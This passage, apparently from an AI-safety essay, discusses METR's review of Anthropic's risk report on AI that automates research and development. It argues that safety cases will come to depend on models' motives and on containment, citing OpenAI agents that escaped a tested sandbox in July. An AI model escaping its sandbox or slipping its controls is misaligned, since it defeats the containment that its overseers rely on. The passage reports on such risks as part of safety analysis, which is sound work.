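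Limited capability is also a safeguard that developers are working to remove. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much greater access to the company's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development.

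As models improve, the case for their safety will have to depend more on their motives and their containers. Relying on containers would require evidence that they can hold a capable model that is trying to get out. Ordinary testing may not provide that evidence, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped in July.
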